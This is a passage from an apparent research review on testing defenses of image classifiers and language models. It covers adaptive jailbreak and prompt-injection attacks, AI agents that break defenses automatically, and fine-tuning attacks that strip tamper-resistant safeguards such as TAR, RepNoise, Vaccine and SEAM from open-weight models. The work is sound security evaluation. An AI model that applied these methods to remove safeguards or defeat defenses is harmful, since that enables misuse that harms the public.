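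Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, and Croce and colleagues invited adaptive attacks on every leaderboard entry. But researchers can easily treat the minimum as the whole test. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists adaptive attacks among the checklist's requirements, presents AutoAttack as a response to the checklist, and then measures robustness with AutoAttack. This may be enough for ordinary models, but it would not be for a new defense.

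### Planting examples for the attack to find

When an attack finds nothing, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a test for weak attacks in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They alter the defended model so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then check whether the attack can find them.

For each test image, their program makes two sets of randomly altered copies, one well inside the attacker's limit and the other exactly at it. It keeps every layer of the defended network except the last, and trains a new last layer to tell the two sets apart. The new classifier gives the original image one label and every copy at the limit the other, so each of those copies is an adversarial example. The researchers then run the original attack on this classifier. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least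 95% of the images and does clearly better than random guessing with about the same number of tries.

For defenses that detect and reject altered images, the test is run twice. The attack first has to find a planted image that the detector accepts, and then one that it rejects. Without the second run, an attack that ignored the detector could pass whenever the detector rejected very few images.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defenses, and it flagged the original evaluations of eleven. Nobody had previously broken two of those eleven defenses. One had a reported accuracy under attack of 60%, but the attack used in its original evaluation found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code allowed some of the model's layers to change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and ran the attack for more steps, accuracy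 fell to 1% or less. The other defense was a detector, which its developers had tested with an attack that didn't take the detector into account. An adaptive attack reduced its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two misses had different causes. In one case, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the developers had aimed their attack away from the label the model predicted rather than away from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not catch this because its specially built classifier never gets the original image wrong.

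All thirteen evaluations turned out to be flawed, so the study provides little evidence of how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. Failing the test also doesn't measure how weak a defense is. For four of the defenses, the later attacks that broke them also failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

### Have researchers changed how they test?

The checklist probably helped make adaptive attacks normal in papers on image classifiers, but it did less to make the results reliable. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective, including AI-Guardian, which Carlini broke in 2023 with the help of a language model. He broke Sabre in 2024, even though the checklist's comparison with gradient-free attacks is meant to detect masked gradients like Sabre's. These two targets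 were hand-picked, so they don't give a failure rate for recent defenses.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly stopped testing adaptively when they moved on to language models. The paper covers defenses against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, and prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads for a user. Developers typically tested these defenses on a fixed list of old attack prompts, or with a general-purpose automated attack given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier.

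Researchers attacked twelve recent defenses with automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and a competition with over 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported success rates near zero. Two of the defenses change how the prompt presents the user's task. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

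These figures cannot be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. But the original papers had claimed near-total protection, and for most of the twelve defenses that claim was wrong by a wide margin.

Language models also had no good equivalent of AutoAttack. On images, a standard program that needs little computation finds adversarial examples far better than any person can. Text is harder to search because it is made of separate pieces that can't be changed by tiny amounts, and a small change in wording can alter a model's behavior unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable, and human experts routinely did better than automated methods. Testing a language-model defense properly may therefore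 require skilled people as well as software.

Some newer papers do better. *RATION* (2026) proposes a defense for AI agents and tests it against attacks designed with knowledge of the defense and run up to 200 times per task. It does not adapt attacks to the rival defenses in the same way, and it acknowledges that this may make the rivals look stronger than they are. *APEX* (2026) avoids this problem by optimizing the attacks separately for every defense it compares. Both papers meet a standard that most of the twelve earlier ones did not, although two papers are too few to establish a trend.

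### AI systems that break defenses

AI systems might be able to test defenses that people don't test thoroughly enough, and Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this. They started from more than 600,000 papers and picked 211 varied defenses with public code, but most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work. The final benchmark has 51 working versions of defenses from 46 papers. This is a poor result for the checklist's rule on releasing code, since code that doesn't run is of little use to an attacker or a reviewer.

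*AutoAdvExBench* gave language models the code of each defense and counted an attack as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the 51 real defenses, for no more than a few dollars each. Another model broke 75% of the 24 defenses that Google researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises, but only 13% of the real ones. Agents often failed well before they could test a defense's security. The best one got only 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form, and no agent broke any of the 16 that used an old version of a programming library. The conference version of the paper, published later that year, reported that several agents together could break 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what AI systems can do now.

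*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new attack algorithms for language models without human help. The resulting algorithms outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods tested. *Claudini* argues that developers should treat this kind of automated search as the minimum test for a defense. Unlike AutoAttack, it could provide a standard procedure that adapts to each target.

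The rule about releasing code conflicts with concerns about misuse. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) points out that researchers can rerun almost none of the adaptive attacks when a new model comes out, because most teams withhold their code and attacking models for fear of misuse. The *Claudini* team, however, published everything. The rule does not carry over easily from small image classifiers, where withholding an attack would protect hardly anyone, to widely used language models, where a working attack can do harm.

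### Objections from developers of defenses

Developers can fairly object that good adaptive attacks are expensive, since they take expert time and computing power, and human testers cost still more. To save money, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested on only a quarter of the images, among other shortcuts, and got accuracies about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. But much of the checklist is cheap. Doubling the number of steps or removing the limit on the size of the change costs about as much as running the original attack again.

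Nasr and colleagues go further and argue that the resources an attack requires should not count for much either. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in the way encryption is, because breaking encryption is far harder. This is a good reply to a developer who claims to stop attackers, but not to one who claims only to increase the resources they need, since judging that claim requires measuring those resources.

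A second complaint is that the standard keeps changing. A defense may pass every known test when it is published and fall to a method invented later. "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019) anticipated this and planned for updates to its list. It also held that if a later attack lowers a defense's accuracy from 99% to 80%, everyone should report 80%, because the original figure was wrong. That is hard on the developer, but users face whatever attacks exist now. The threat model stays fixed, so nobody can refute a claim by changing the attacker's limits afterwards. New methods have also mattered less than this complaint suggests. Tramèr and colleagues needed none to break thirteen defenses, and Nasr and colleagues relied on existing ideas, applied with more care and computing power.

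The strongest complaint is that calling a defense "broken" ignores partial gains. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defense is not robust if any adaptive attack beats it. That is the right standard for a claim of robustness, but a developer choosing between two imperfect safeguards needs to know how much each one helps. The checklist recommends a graph of attack success against the size of the allowed change, which would show the difference.

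*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each of four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For two of the models, the estimate was under $300 each. For the other two, FAR.AI found no method that worked across requests for less than an estimated $14,000. A verdict of "broken" or "not broken" would miss most of that difference. But the estimates are too high if the testers missed a cheaper attack, so developers who claim partial gains need adaptive attacks just as much as those who claim full resistance. Small gains may be especially doubtful, because a slightly weak attack is enough to produce one, as happened with MeanSparse.

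## What changes when the attacker can edit the weights?

An attacker who can edit a model's weights has much more freedom than one who can only alter an image, but also has a harder goal. Both attacks can be written as a search for the worst case.

### The two problems side by side

For an image classifier, the worst case is the inner part of the adversarial training formula:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta; x+\delta, y)$$

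The image $x$ and its correct label $y$ are given. The developer chooses the weights $\theta$, the attacker chooses the change $\delta$, and whoever states the threat model chooses $\epsilon$, the maximum size of $\delta$.

In tampering, the attacker picks a method $a$ that turns the released weights $\theta$ into altered weights $a(\theta)$:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H(a(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{cost}(a) \le B, \quad U(a(\theta)) \ge u$$

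$H$ is a measure of harm, such as the StrongREJECT score. $U$ is a measure of general ability, such as MMLU-Pro accuracy, and $u$ is the lowest ability at which an attack still counts. $\mathcal{A}$ is the class of attacks, for example all forms of fine-tuning, and $B$ is the budget. The developer or tester who states the claim chooses everything except the attack $a$, but a real attacker can ignore $\mathcal{A}$ and $B$.

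A safeguard is tamper-resistant at harm level $h$, for attacks $\mathcal{A}$ and budget $B$, if this maximum stays below $h$ and the released model's ability is at least $u$. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the TAR defense, uses a looser definition, under which a safeguard is tamper-resistant if safety stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. This definition allows an occasional successful attack, which the maximum does not.

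Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also reverse the definition in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They fix the attacker's target and ask for the fewest training steps in which any attack in the class can reach it. A safeguard withstands a budget of $B$ steps if every successful attack needs more than $B$. This version suits a developer who claims only to make attacks harder, because the step count can be compared with the count for an undefended model.

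The maximum includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that image defenses should resist future attacks within the threat model as well as existing ones. Testers can try only some of the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$, so the worst harm they find is a lower bound on the true maximum.

### Advantages for the attacker

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate in language models than they were in image classifiers. One example is the "un-finetunable" model, whose safeguards are meant to survive fine-tuning. They say that someone attacking such a model is strictly more powerful than someone attacking an image classifier, because the model's attacker can change the input in any way and can also change the model.

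The limit $\epsilon$ has no natural equivalent for weights. In image research, it roughly ensures that the altered picture still shows the same thing, since turning a cat into a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an interesting attack. But a large change to a language model's weights is a valid attack if the result is useful to the attacker. Some developers train their models to withstand weight changes up to a certain size, but *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing enforces such a limit after release. The budget and the ability floor must replace $\epsilon$, and people can reasonably disagree about both.

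A failed attack is also harder to interpret. On an image classifier, the tester mainly has to check that the gradient with respect to the input leads to adversarial examples. For tampering, the tester has to make the same check on the gradient with respect to the weights, which Rando and colleagues say often has 1,000 times as many dimensions. The ratio can be far larger, since an 8-billion-parameter model has about 2.6 million times as many weights as the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. The tester also has to choose the training data, training length and many other settings, and a bad choice can make an attack fail even if the safeguard is weak, so Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations of nearly every attack on each of their 21 models.

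As Zloczower and colleagues put it, the developer acts once, before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. A developer could train the safeguard for longer, but the attacker can always add more steps after release. The 2019 checklist's rule about doubling the number of steps therefore applies directly to fine-tuning attacks. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses and found that all of them were designed against a limited attacker, such as one who trains only briefly.

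Attackers can also retry in private, test each result, and keep the best. If a fine-tuning run has a 20% chance of removing a safeguard, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of at least one success. The failed runs should also count toward $B$. Hossain and colleagues measure risk by the worst harm across all attacks, and use the average across malicious attacks as a rough guide to how much an attacker would need to search.

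Finally, harm is harder to score than a wrong label. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers, and Rando and colleagues note that such judges are less reliable than people and can be attacked themselves. Non-experts also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. If a defense filters answers much as the judge does, it can get a nearly perfect score and still let through the harmful answers that the judge misses. A harm classifier can also flag repetitive or garbled text as harmful, according to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), so an attack that merely wrecks the model may look successful.

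Results are easier to reproduce with open-weight models because everyone can test exactly the same file, whereas companies often update closed models without announcing it. Accordingly, Rando and colleagues don't list reproducibility among the problems of un-finetunable models.

### Advantages for the defender

An attacker on an image classifier succeeds by causing one wrong label, but someone who tampers with a language model usually needs correct, detailed answers to many questions, so the model must both comply and remain capable. Zloczower and colleagues point out that a defense can therefore work either by stopping the model from learning the harmful behavior or by making it lose its general ability in the process. Image defenses have no equivalent of the second method.

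Rando and colleagues disagree in part. They say that attackers no longer need to preserve a model's general abilities as long as they get the harmful information. This is right for someone who wants a single recipe and can recognize a correct one, but it's less convincing for someone who needs help with planning and troubleshooting over several weeks. Hossain and colleagues take a middle position. They concede that an attack might succeed without preserving ability, and they report results with their usual 10% limit on ability loss, with a looser limit, and with no limit, so readers can judge for either kind of attacker.

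The tamperer also needs data and skill, whereas someone attacking an image classifier needs only the image and a way to compute or estimate the gradient. How much the need for data and skill helps the defender depends on the safeguard. Removing refusals can take as few as ten examples, and large sets of harmful requests and answers are public. Restoring knowledge that a model really lacks should require text that contains the knowledge. People without expertise may not know which text to use or whether the model's new answers are right.

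Cost can deter attackers too. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, since with that much they could train a new model without safeguards. This roughly caps the attack budgets a developer needs to worry about. The cap may be much lower in practice if another model would serve the attacker just as well.

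Some researchers think that the defender's task is also simpler. An image classifier must label an image "guacamole" only when it shows guacamole, so the right answer depends on the input, whereas a language model should never give instructions for explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Their objection is strong for safeguards that rely on refusal, but weaker if the model lacks the knowledge altogether.

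### Ability has to be measured against the undefended model

Overwriting a model's weights with noise would make it extremely tamper-resistant, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, but also useless. A test of general ability exposes this only if the tester chooses the right baseline. Suppose an undefended model and two defended versions get these invented results:

| | Undefended | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
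|---|---|---|---|
| Ability before the attack | 60 | 57 | 20 |
| Ability after the worst attack | 58 | 55 | 19 |
| Harm after the worst attack | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

If the tester allows each model to lose 10% of its pre-attack ability, the floor is 51.3 for A and 18 for B, and both attacks count. B can hardly answer any questions, including harmful ones, so its harm score is lower, which makes it look like the better safeguard.

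If the tester instead allows a 10% loss from the undefended model's ability, the floor is 54 for both models. Before any attack, A passes and B fails. A then gets a harm score of 0.60. The tester has to apply the floor to the released model as well as the attacked one. Otherwise, no attacked version of B would reach 54, so no attack would count, and B would appear perfectly secure despite its low ability.

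Hossain and colleagues measured each model's loss of ability relative to its level before the attack. Under that rule, a model with the TAR defense had a worst-case harm score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it had scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. The researchers reported this drop separately, so careful readers could see the problem. Low ability can also make small models look resistant. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model refused about as often as the 8-billion-parameter one, but its harm score was lower because its answers were worse.

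A drawback of the common floor is that a safeguard that leaves ability at 55 would pass, but an attack that lowered it by two more points would not count. Testers can deal with this by reporting the worst harm at several floors.

### What a safe's rating covers

The TL-15 safe rating, which Qi and colleagues use to illustrate a limited but useful claim, closely matches the definition above. The stated tools correspond to $\mathcal{A}$ and the fifteen minutes to $B$. The harm level $h$ corresponds to the rating's definition of success, which according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* is opening the door or cutting a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. Because success is defined only for the door and front face, a buyer who keeps the safe where burglars can reach the back knows that the rating doesn't cover that side.

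According to Dean Safe's *truth about tl ratings commercial security safes*, the rating also counts only the time a tool is working on the safe, and the clock stops while the testers replace a broken drill bit. A real burglary would therefore take longer than fifteen minutes. A budget in training steps similarly leaves out the time spent collecting data and trying different settings. Rosati and colleagues count only training steps in their definition, and say that anyone who makes a claim about total compute must state the compute used for preparation separately.

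However, a safe that resists attack for fifteen minutes is useful mainly because a burglar may have to leave before an alarm brings the police. Someone with a downloaded model has no such deadline. They can also share the model once they have tampered with it, whereas opening one safe doesn't open others of its type. A developer who adopts this kind of rating therefore has to explain why the chosen budget would stop or deter the attackers in question.

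### Do past failures predict new ones?

Adaptive attacks overturned most of the claims tested in the 2018 and 2020 studies of image defenses, and Nasr and colleagues found that they also overturned most of those made for newer language-model defenses. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make progress on narrow, well-defined problems, they have little hope with broader and vaguer ones. But an attacker who can edit the weights has more power but also needs to achieve more, so tampering isn't simply a harder version of the image problem. Failure on images therefore doesn't logically imply that the next tamper-resistant safeguard will fail.

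Past failures of adversarial defenses are stronger evidence about tamper resistance where they came from poor testing. Developers of tamper-resistant models can still stop an attack too early, choose bad settings for it, or report an average that hides the one attack that works. They still have little reason to look for a successful attack once their own attempts fail.

Gradient masking also has a close equivalent. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked partly by causing instability in the first steps of fine-tuning, which an attacker can avoid. Rosati and colleagues describe a more general problem, which a toy model can illustrate. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs because both products are 1. But a small training step changes the product by an amount proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 for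 the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the second model learns about fifty times faster at first.

Rosati and colleagues applied this kind of rescaling to two models from *Deep Ignorance*, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. When fine-tuned on biology questions, the unfiltered model typically reached 60% accuracy on the training questions after 125 steps, and the filtered model after 150. Rescaling slowed the unfiltered model to 225 steps and sped up the filtered one to 125, without changing what either model could do before fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. That goes beyond their evidence. They did three runs per condition and trained for fewer than 300 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had reported resistance over thousands. But the experiment does show that models can learn at different speeds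 for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge.

Other findings from image classifiers do not carry over. Researchers have found no way to rid image classifiers of adversarial examples, but the developer of a language model can at least try to leave dangerous knowledge out, so that the attacker has to supply it. Adversarial training, the main success with images, may not carry over either. It searches for the worst change at every stage of training, which is manageable when each change must be tiny. Simulating thousands of fine-tuning steps at every stage would take vastly more computation, so developers simulate short attacks and hope that the protection holds against longer ones.

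The concern that one small group chose the targets also applies beyond image defenses. Carlini and Tramèr both worked on the study by Nasr and colleagues and on *Position*, and Carlini also worked with Qi and colleagues on their tests of TAR.

The record is therefore good evidence that developers' tests overstate resistance, but poor evidence about what resistance is possible. If only the developer has tested a safeguard, outsiders should expect its reported resistance to shrink under adaptive attack, probably by a lot. They have much less reason to expect it to vanish, since some of the broken image defenses kept part of their protection. Once independent researchers have seriously tried to break a particular safeguard, their results should count for far more than the history of image classifiers.

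## How are tamper-resistant safeguards meant to work?

Most of these safeguards either keep harmful training from succeeding or make it ruin the model. The research began with a small experiment by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a model that stayed useful for its intended purpose but was so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker might as well start from scratch. They expressed the attacker's head start as a difference:

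$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M(f(\theta^r, D_n))$$

Here $f$ is a way of fine-tuning, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of ways the attacker can try, $D_n$ is a set of $n$ harmful examples, and $M$ measures performance on the harmful task. $\theta$ are the released weights, and $\theta^r$ are random weights. If the difference is zero or negative, the released model gives the attacker no advantage.

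Henderson and colleagues' method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), trains the model against a simulated attacker, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps. MLAC then adjusts the original weights so that the attacker ends up with a high loss on that task, while keeping the loss on the permitted task low. On a yes-or-no task, this can teach the model to be wrong every time, and an attacker could then get the right answers by reversing the model's. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker correct for reversed answers.

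They tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a random network learned the blocked task from ten examples. Attackers could train for up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of settings, but they did only about as well as they would have starting from a random network. Simulating 16 attack steps was enough to achieve this, while a version that simulated none gave no protection.

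Henderson and colleagues presented this as a first step. They blocked one known task in one tiny model, using data for that task, and did not check whether the model could still learn new harmless tasks. They also warned against overconfidence and expected attackers to find ways around some of these defenses.

### Two strategies and four templates

In their survey of fifteen defenses, Zloczower and colleagues call the two strategies anchoring and self-destruction. Anchoring tries to stop the attacker from lowering the harmful loss $L_h$, the model's average error in predicting harmful answers. Self-destruction lets the harmful loss fall but tries to make the capability loss $L_c$, the error on ordinary tasks, rise at the same time. Twelve of the defenses mainly use anchoring, and three mainly use self-destruction. Despite the title of the 2022 paper, MLAC is an anchoring defense, because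 it tries to stop the model from learning the harmful task rather than to damage the model.

The survey also sorts the defenses into four templates by how the training objective represents the future attacker. All four start from an ordinary alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}} = L_s + L_c$, where $L_s$ is low if the model refuses harmful requests. The sorting is approximate, since one defense combines two templates, and Zloczower and colleagues put another defense, AntiDote, under one template in their table and a different one in their text.

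### Bounded changes: Vaccine

The first template trains a model to stay safe and useful when something disturbs it slightly:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

This is adversarial training again, except that the change $\delta$, chosen from an allowed set $\Delta$, affects the inside of the model instead of an image. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to ordinary ability.

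In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) applied the idea to a model's activations. They noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifted the activations the model produced for its own safety-training examples, and that the shift grew with the share of harmful data. They conjectured that this drift broke the safeguards. Vaccine therefore shifts each layer's activations in the direction that raises the loss fastest, up to a total size $\rho$, and trains the model to give the safe answer anyway. This takes two passes through the model per training step instead of one.

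Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. The attacker supplies some harmful examples, but the company controls the training. In this setting, they reported harmfulness scores up to 9.8% lower than after ordinary safety training, while performance on the customer's task fell by at most 1.8%. They make no claim about attackers who have the weights.

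*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) tested Vaccine against such an attacker. An automatic classifier scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. After a mild attack with 1,000 harmful examples, the Vaccine model scored 0.28 and the undefended one 0.47. With 10,000 examples, the scores were about 0.73 and 0.74, so Vaccine gave almost no protection.

The template assumes the attack changes the model no more than $\Delta$ allows, and in the way $\Delta$ describes. Testers should therefore try larger changes, using more steps, more data or higher learning rates. They should also try other kinds of change, since a model that tolerates shifted activations may not tolerate edited weights.

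### Removing harmful information: RepNoise

Instead of protecting the refusals, a developer can try to destroy what the attacker hopes to recover:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h)$$

The minus sign means that training raises the harmful loss. $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalizes useful structure in the model's activations on the harmful texts $D_h$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two terms.

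Rosati and colleagues built RepNoise on this template because they found that raising the loss on harmful text was not enough. Doing so mostly changed the last layers and left harmful information in earlier ones, where fine-tuning could quickly recover it. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text toward random noise throughout the network. The depth seems to matter, because when the researchers left roughly the first ten layers unchanged during defense training, the model was as harmful after an attack as an undefended one.

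Rosati and colleagues presented RepNoise as the first defense for text-generating models that still works when the developer has no control over the weights. They limited this claim to attacks that use data similar to the defense's own. In their main attacks, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates. The undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Scores on general benchmarks fell by at most two points. The defense also held against attacks using a category of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, that the researchers had left out of the defense training.

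They admitted serious limits. Higher learning rates, more data or a thorough search for good attack settings could still defeat RepNoise, and the defense was sensitive to its own settings. Even switching to a different set of harmful questions could break it. The researchers concluded that it was not yet a comprehensive defense. (When Qi and colleagues retested it in 2024, it proved more fragile still.)

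The withheld categories were a fairly easy test, since they came from the same dataset as the rest. This template assumes that the developer's harmful examples resemble the attacker's, and that noise in the activations for those examples means the information is gone. The natural tests are to train the model on unfamiliar harmful data and to train it for longer, which could rebuild the activations or recover information that the noise didn't remove.

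### Simulated attacks: TAR

The look-ahead template generalizes MLAC. It applies a penalty $R$ to the model as it would be after an attack:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

For an anchoring defense, $R$ is high if the attacked copy $\theta'$ has become harmful. The same template can produce self-destruction. CTRAP, for example, trains the attacked copy to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error message.

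A model with a single weight shows the basic limitation. Let the harmful loss be $L_h = \theta^2/2$ and the capability loss be $L_c = (\theta-1)^2/2$, so the model is most harmful at $\theta = 0$ and most useful at $\theta = 1$. An attack succeeds once $L_h$ drops below 0.5, when $\theta$ drops below 1. The gradient of $L_h$ is $\theta$, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each attack step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9. An undefended model at $\theta = 1$ therefore fails on the first step.

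Now the developer simulates $K = 10$ steps, which leave the copy at $0.9^{10}\theta$, or about $0.35\theta$. Suppose $R$ is zero if the attack has not yet succeeded and enormous if it has. The developer then has to start at $1/0.9^{10}$, or about 2.87. Starting any higher would cost ability without lowering the penalty. A real attacker who follows the same procedure gets these results:

| Attack step | $\theta$ | Harmful loss | Capability loss |
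|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.87 | 4.11 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The first ten steps return the model to its undefended state, restoring its lost ability along the way, and the eleventh breaks the safeguard. To survive 20 steps, the developer would have to start at about 8.2, where the capability loss is 26, fifteen times as high. An attacker who doubles the learning rate breaks the ten-step defense in five steps.

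Real defenses can hold for many more steps than were simulated in training. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR against 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps. In every version, the attacker's loss stayed high at first and then fell, and it fell later in versions trained against more simulated steps. They reported that the 64-step version resisted consistently for about 500 real steps. By 1,000 steps, the result depended on the order of the training data, a problem that Qi and colleagues had discovered.

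TAR starts with a model that has already been through an ordinary unlearning method, and then minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard survives the attack, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model keeps its general ability. Each round simulates a fine-tuning attack and measures $L_{\text{TR}}$ at several points during it. The program computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had shifted the model by a fixed amount. It uses this approximation because working out exactly how the original weights affect the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation.

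The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell back. To block weapons-related knowledge, they therefore maximized the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when the model assigns equal probability to every possible next piece of text. With this objective, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

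"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". The evidence came from up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%, and on the unrelated parts of MMLU. RMU is Li and colleagues' unlearning method.

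| Subject | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, RMU after attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, TAR before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

This is a large improvement over RMU, but the WMDP figures after attacks are averages, not worst cases. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates. TAR also lowered general ability by 7 to 13 points before any attack. The gain was much smaller for refusals. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it.

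They also admitted that they had studied only supervised fine-tuning, that larger models would need training methods that use less compute, and that attackers could eventually get around the safeguard. When TAR withstood an attack, the model's general ability was low afterwards. This makes the model less useful to attackers, but an ordinary user who fine-tunes it on data that happens to include some of the blocked material could damage it by accident.

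One experiment shows how much TAR depends on the choice of simulated attacks. An early version failed against a two-stage attack, which left WMDP biology accuracy at 58.7%. Once Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of this attack to the training, accuracy after the full attack fell to 29.7%. They took this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but it is also evidence that an attack nobody thought to simulate may work. A look-ahead defense relies on real attacks resembling the simulated ones, so testers should run longer attacks and methods that the developer did not simulate.

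### Opposing gradients: SEAM

The last template simulates no attack. It tries to link progress on harmful tasks to failure on harmless ones:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$$

$D_h$ and $D_c$ are sets of harmful and harmless examples. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, created the link in SEAM by using the cosine similarity between two gradients as a loss:

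$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\| \, \|g_b\|}$$

Here $g_a$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. The loss is lowest, at -1, when the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a small step of size $\eta$ to lower the harmful loss changes the harmless loss by about $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$. If $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (-0.8, 0.6)$, a step of 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.08.

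A short attack might not damage the model enough this way, so SEAM also raises the harmful loss in advance, which means the attacker has to lower it further. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and this refusal training is its only direct protection for general ability. SEAM fits the survey's template only loosely because it has no separate term for performance on harmless tasks.

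Wang and colleagues claimed that weak attacks on a model protected by SEAM fail to make it harmful, while strong ones destroy its general abilities. Their standard attack on Llama-2-7b used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps, at five learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. SEAM had the lowest harmfulness of all the defenses they compared. At the highest learning rate, the model's average score on four general benchmarks fell from about 51% to under 30%, close to guessing on some of them. The researchers also varied the amount of data, the fine-tuning method and the optimizer. They reported that none of these attacks compromised the model, which they defined as raising its harmfulness above 10% while its benchmark average stayed above 30%.

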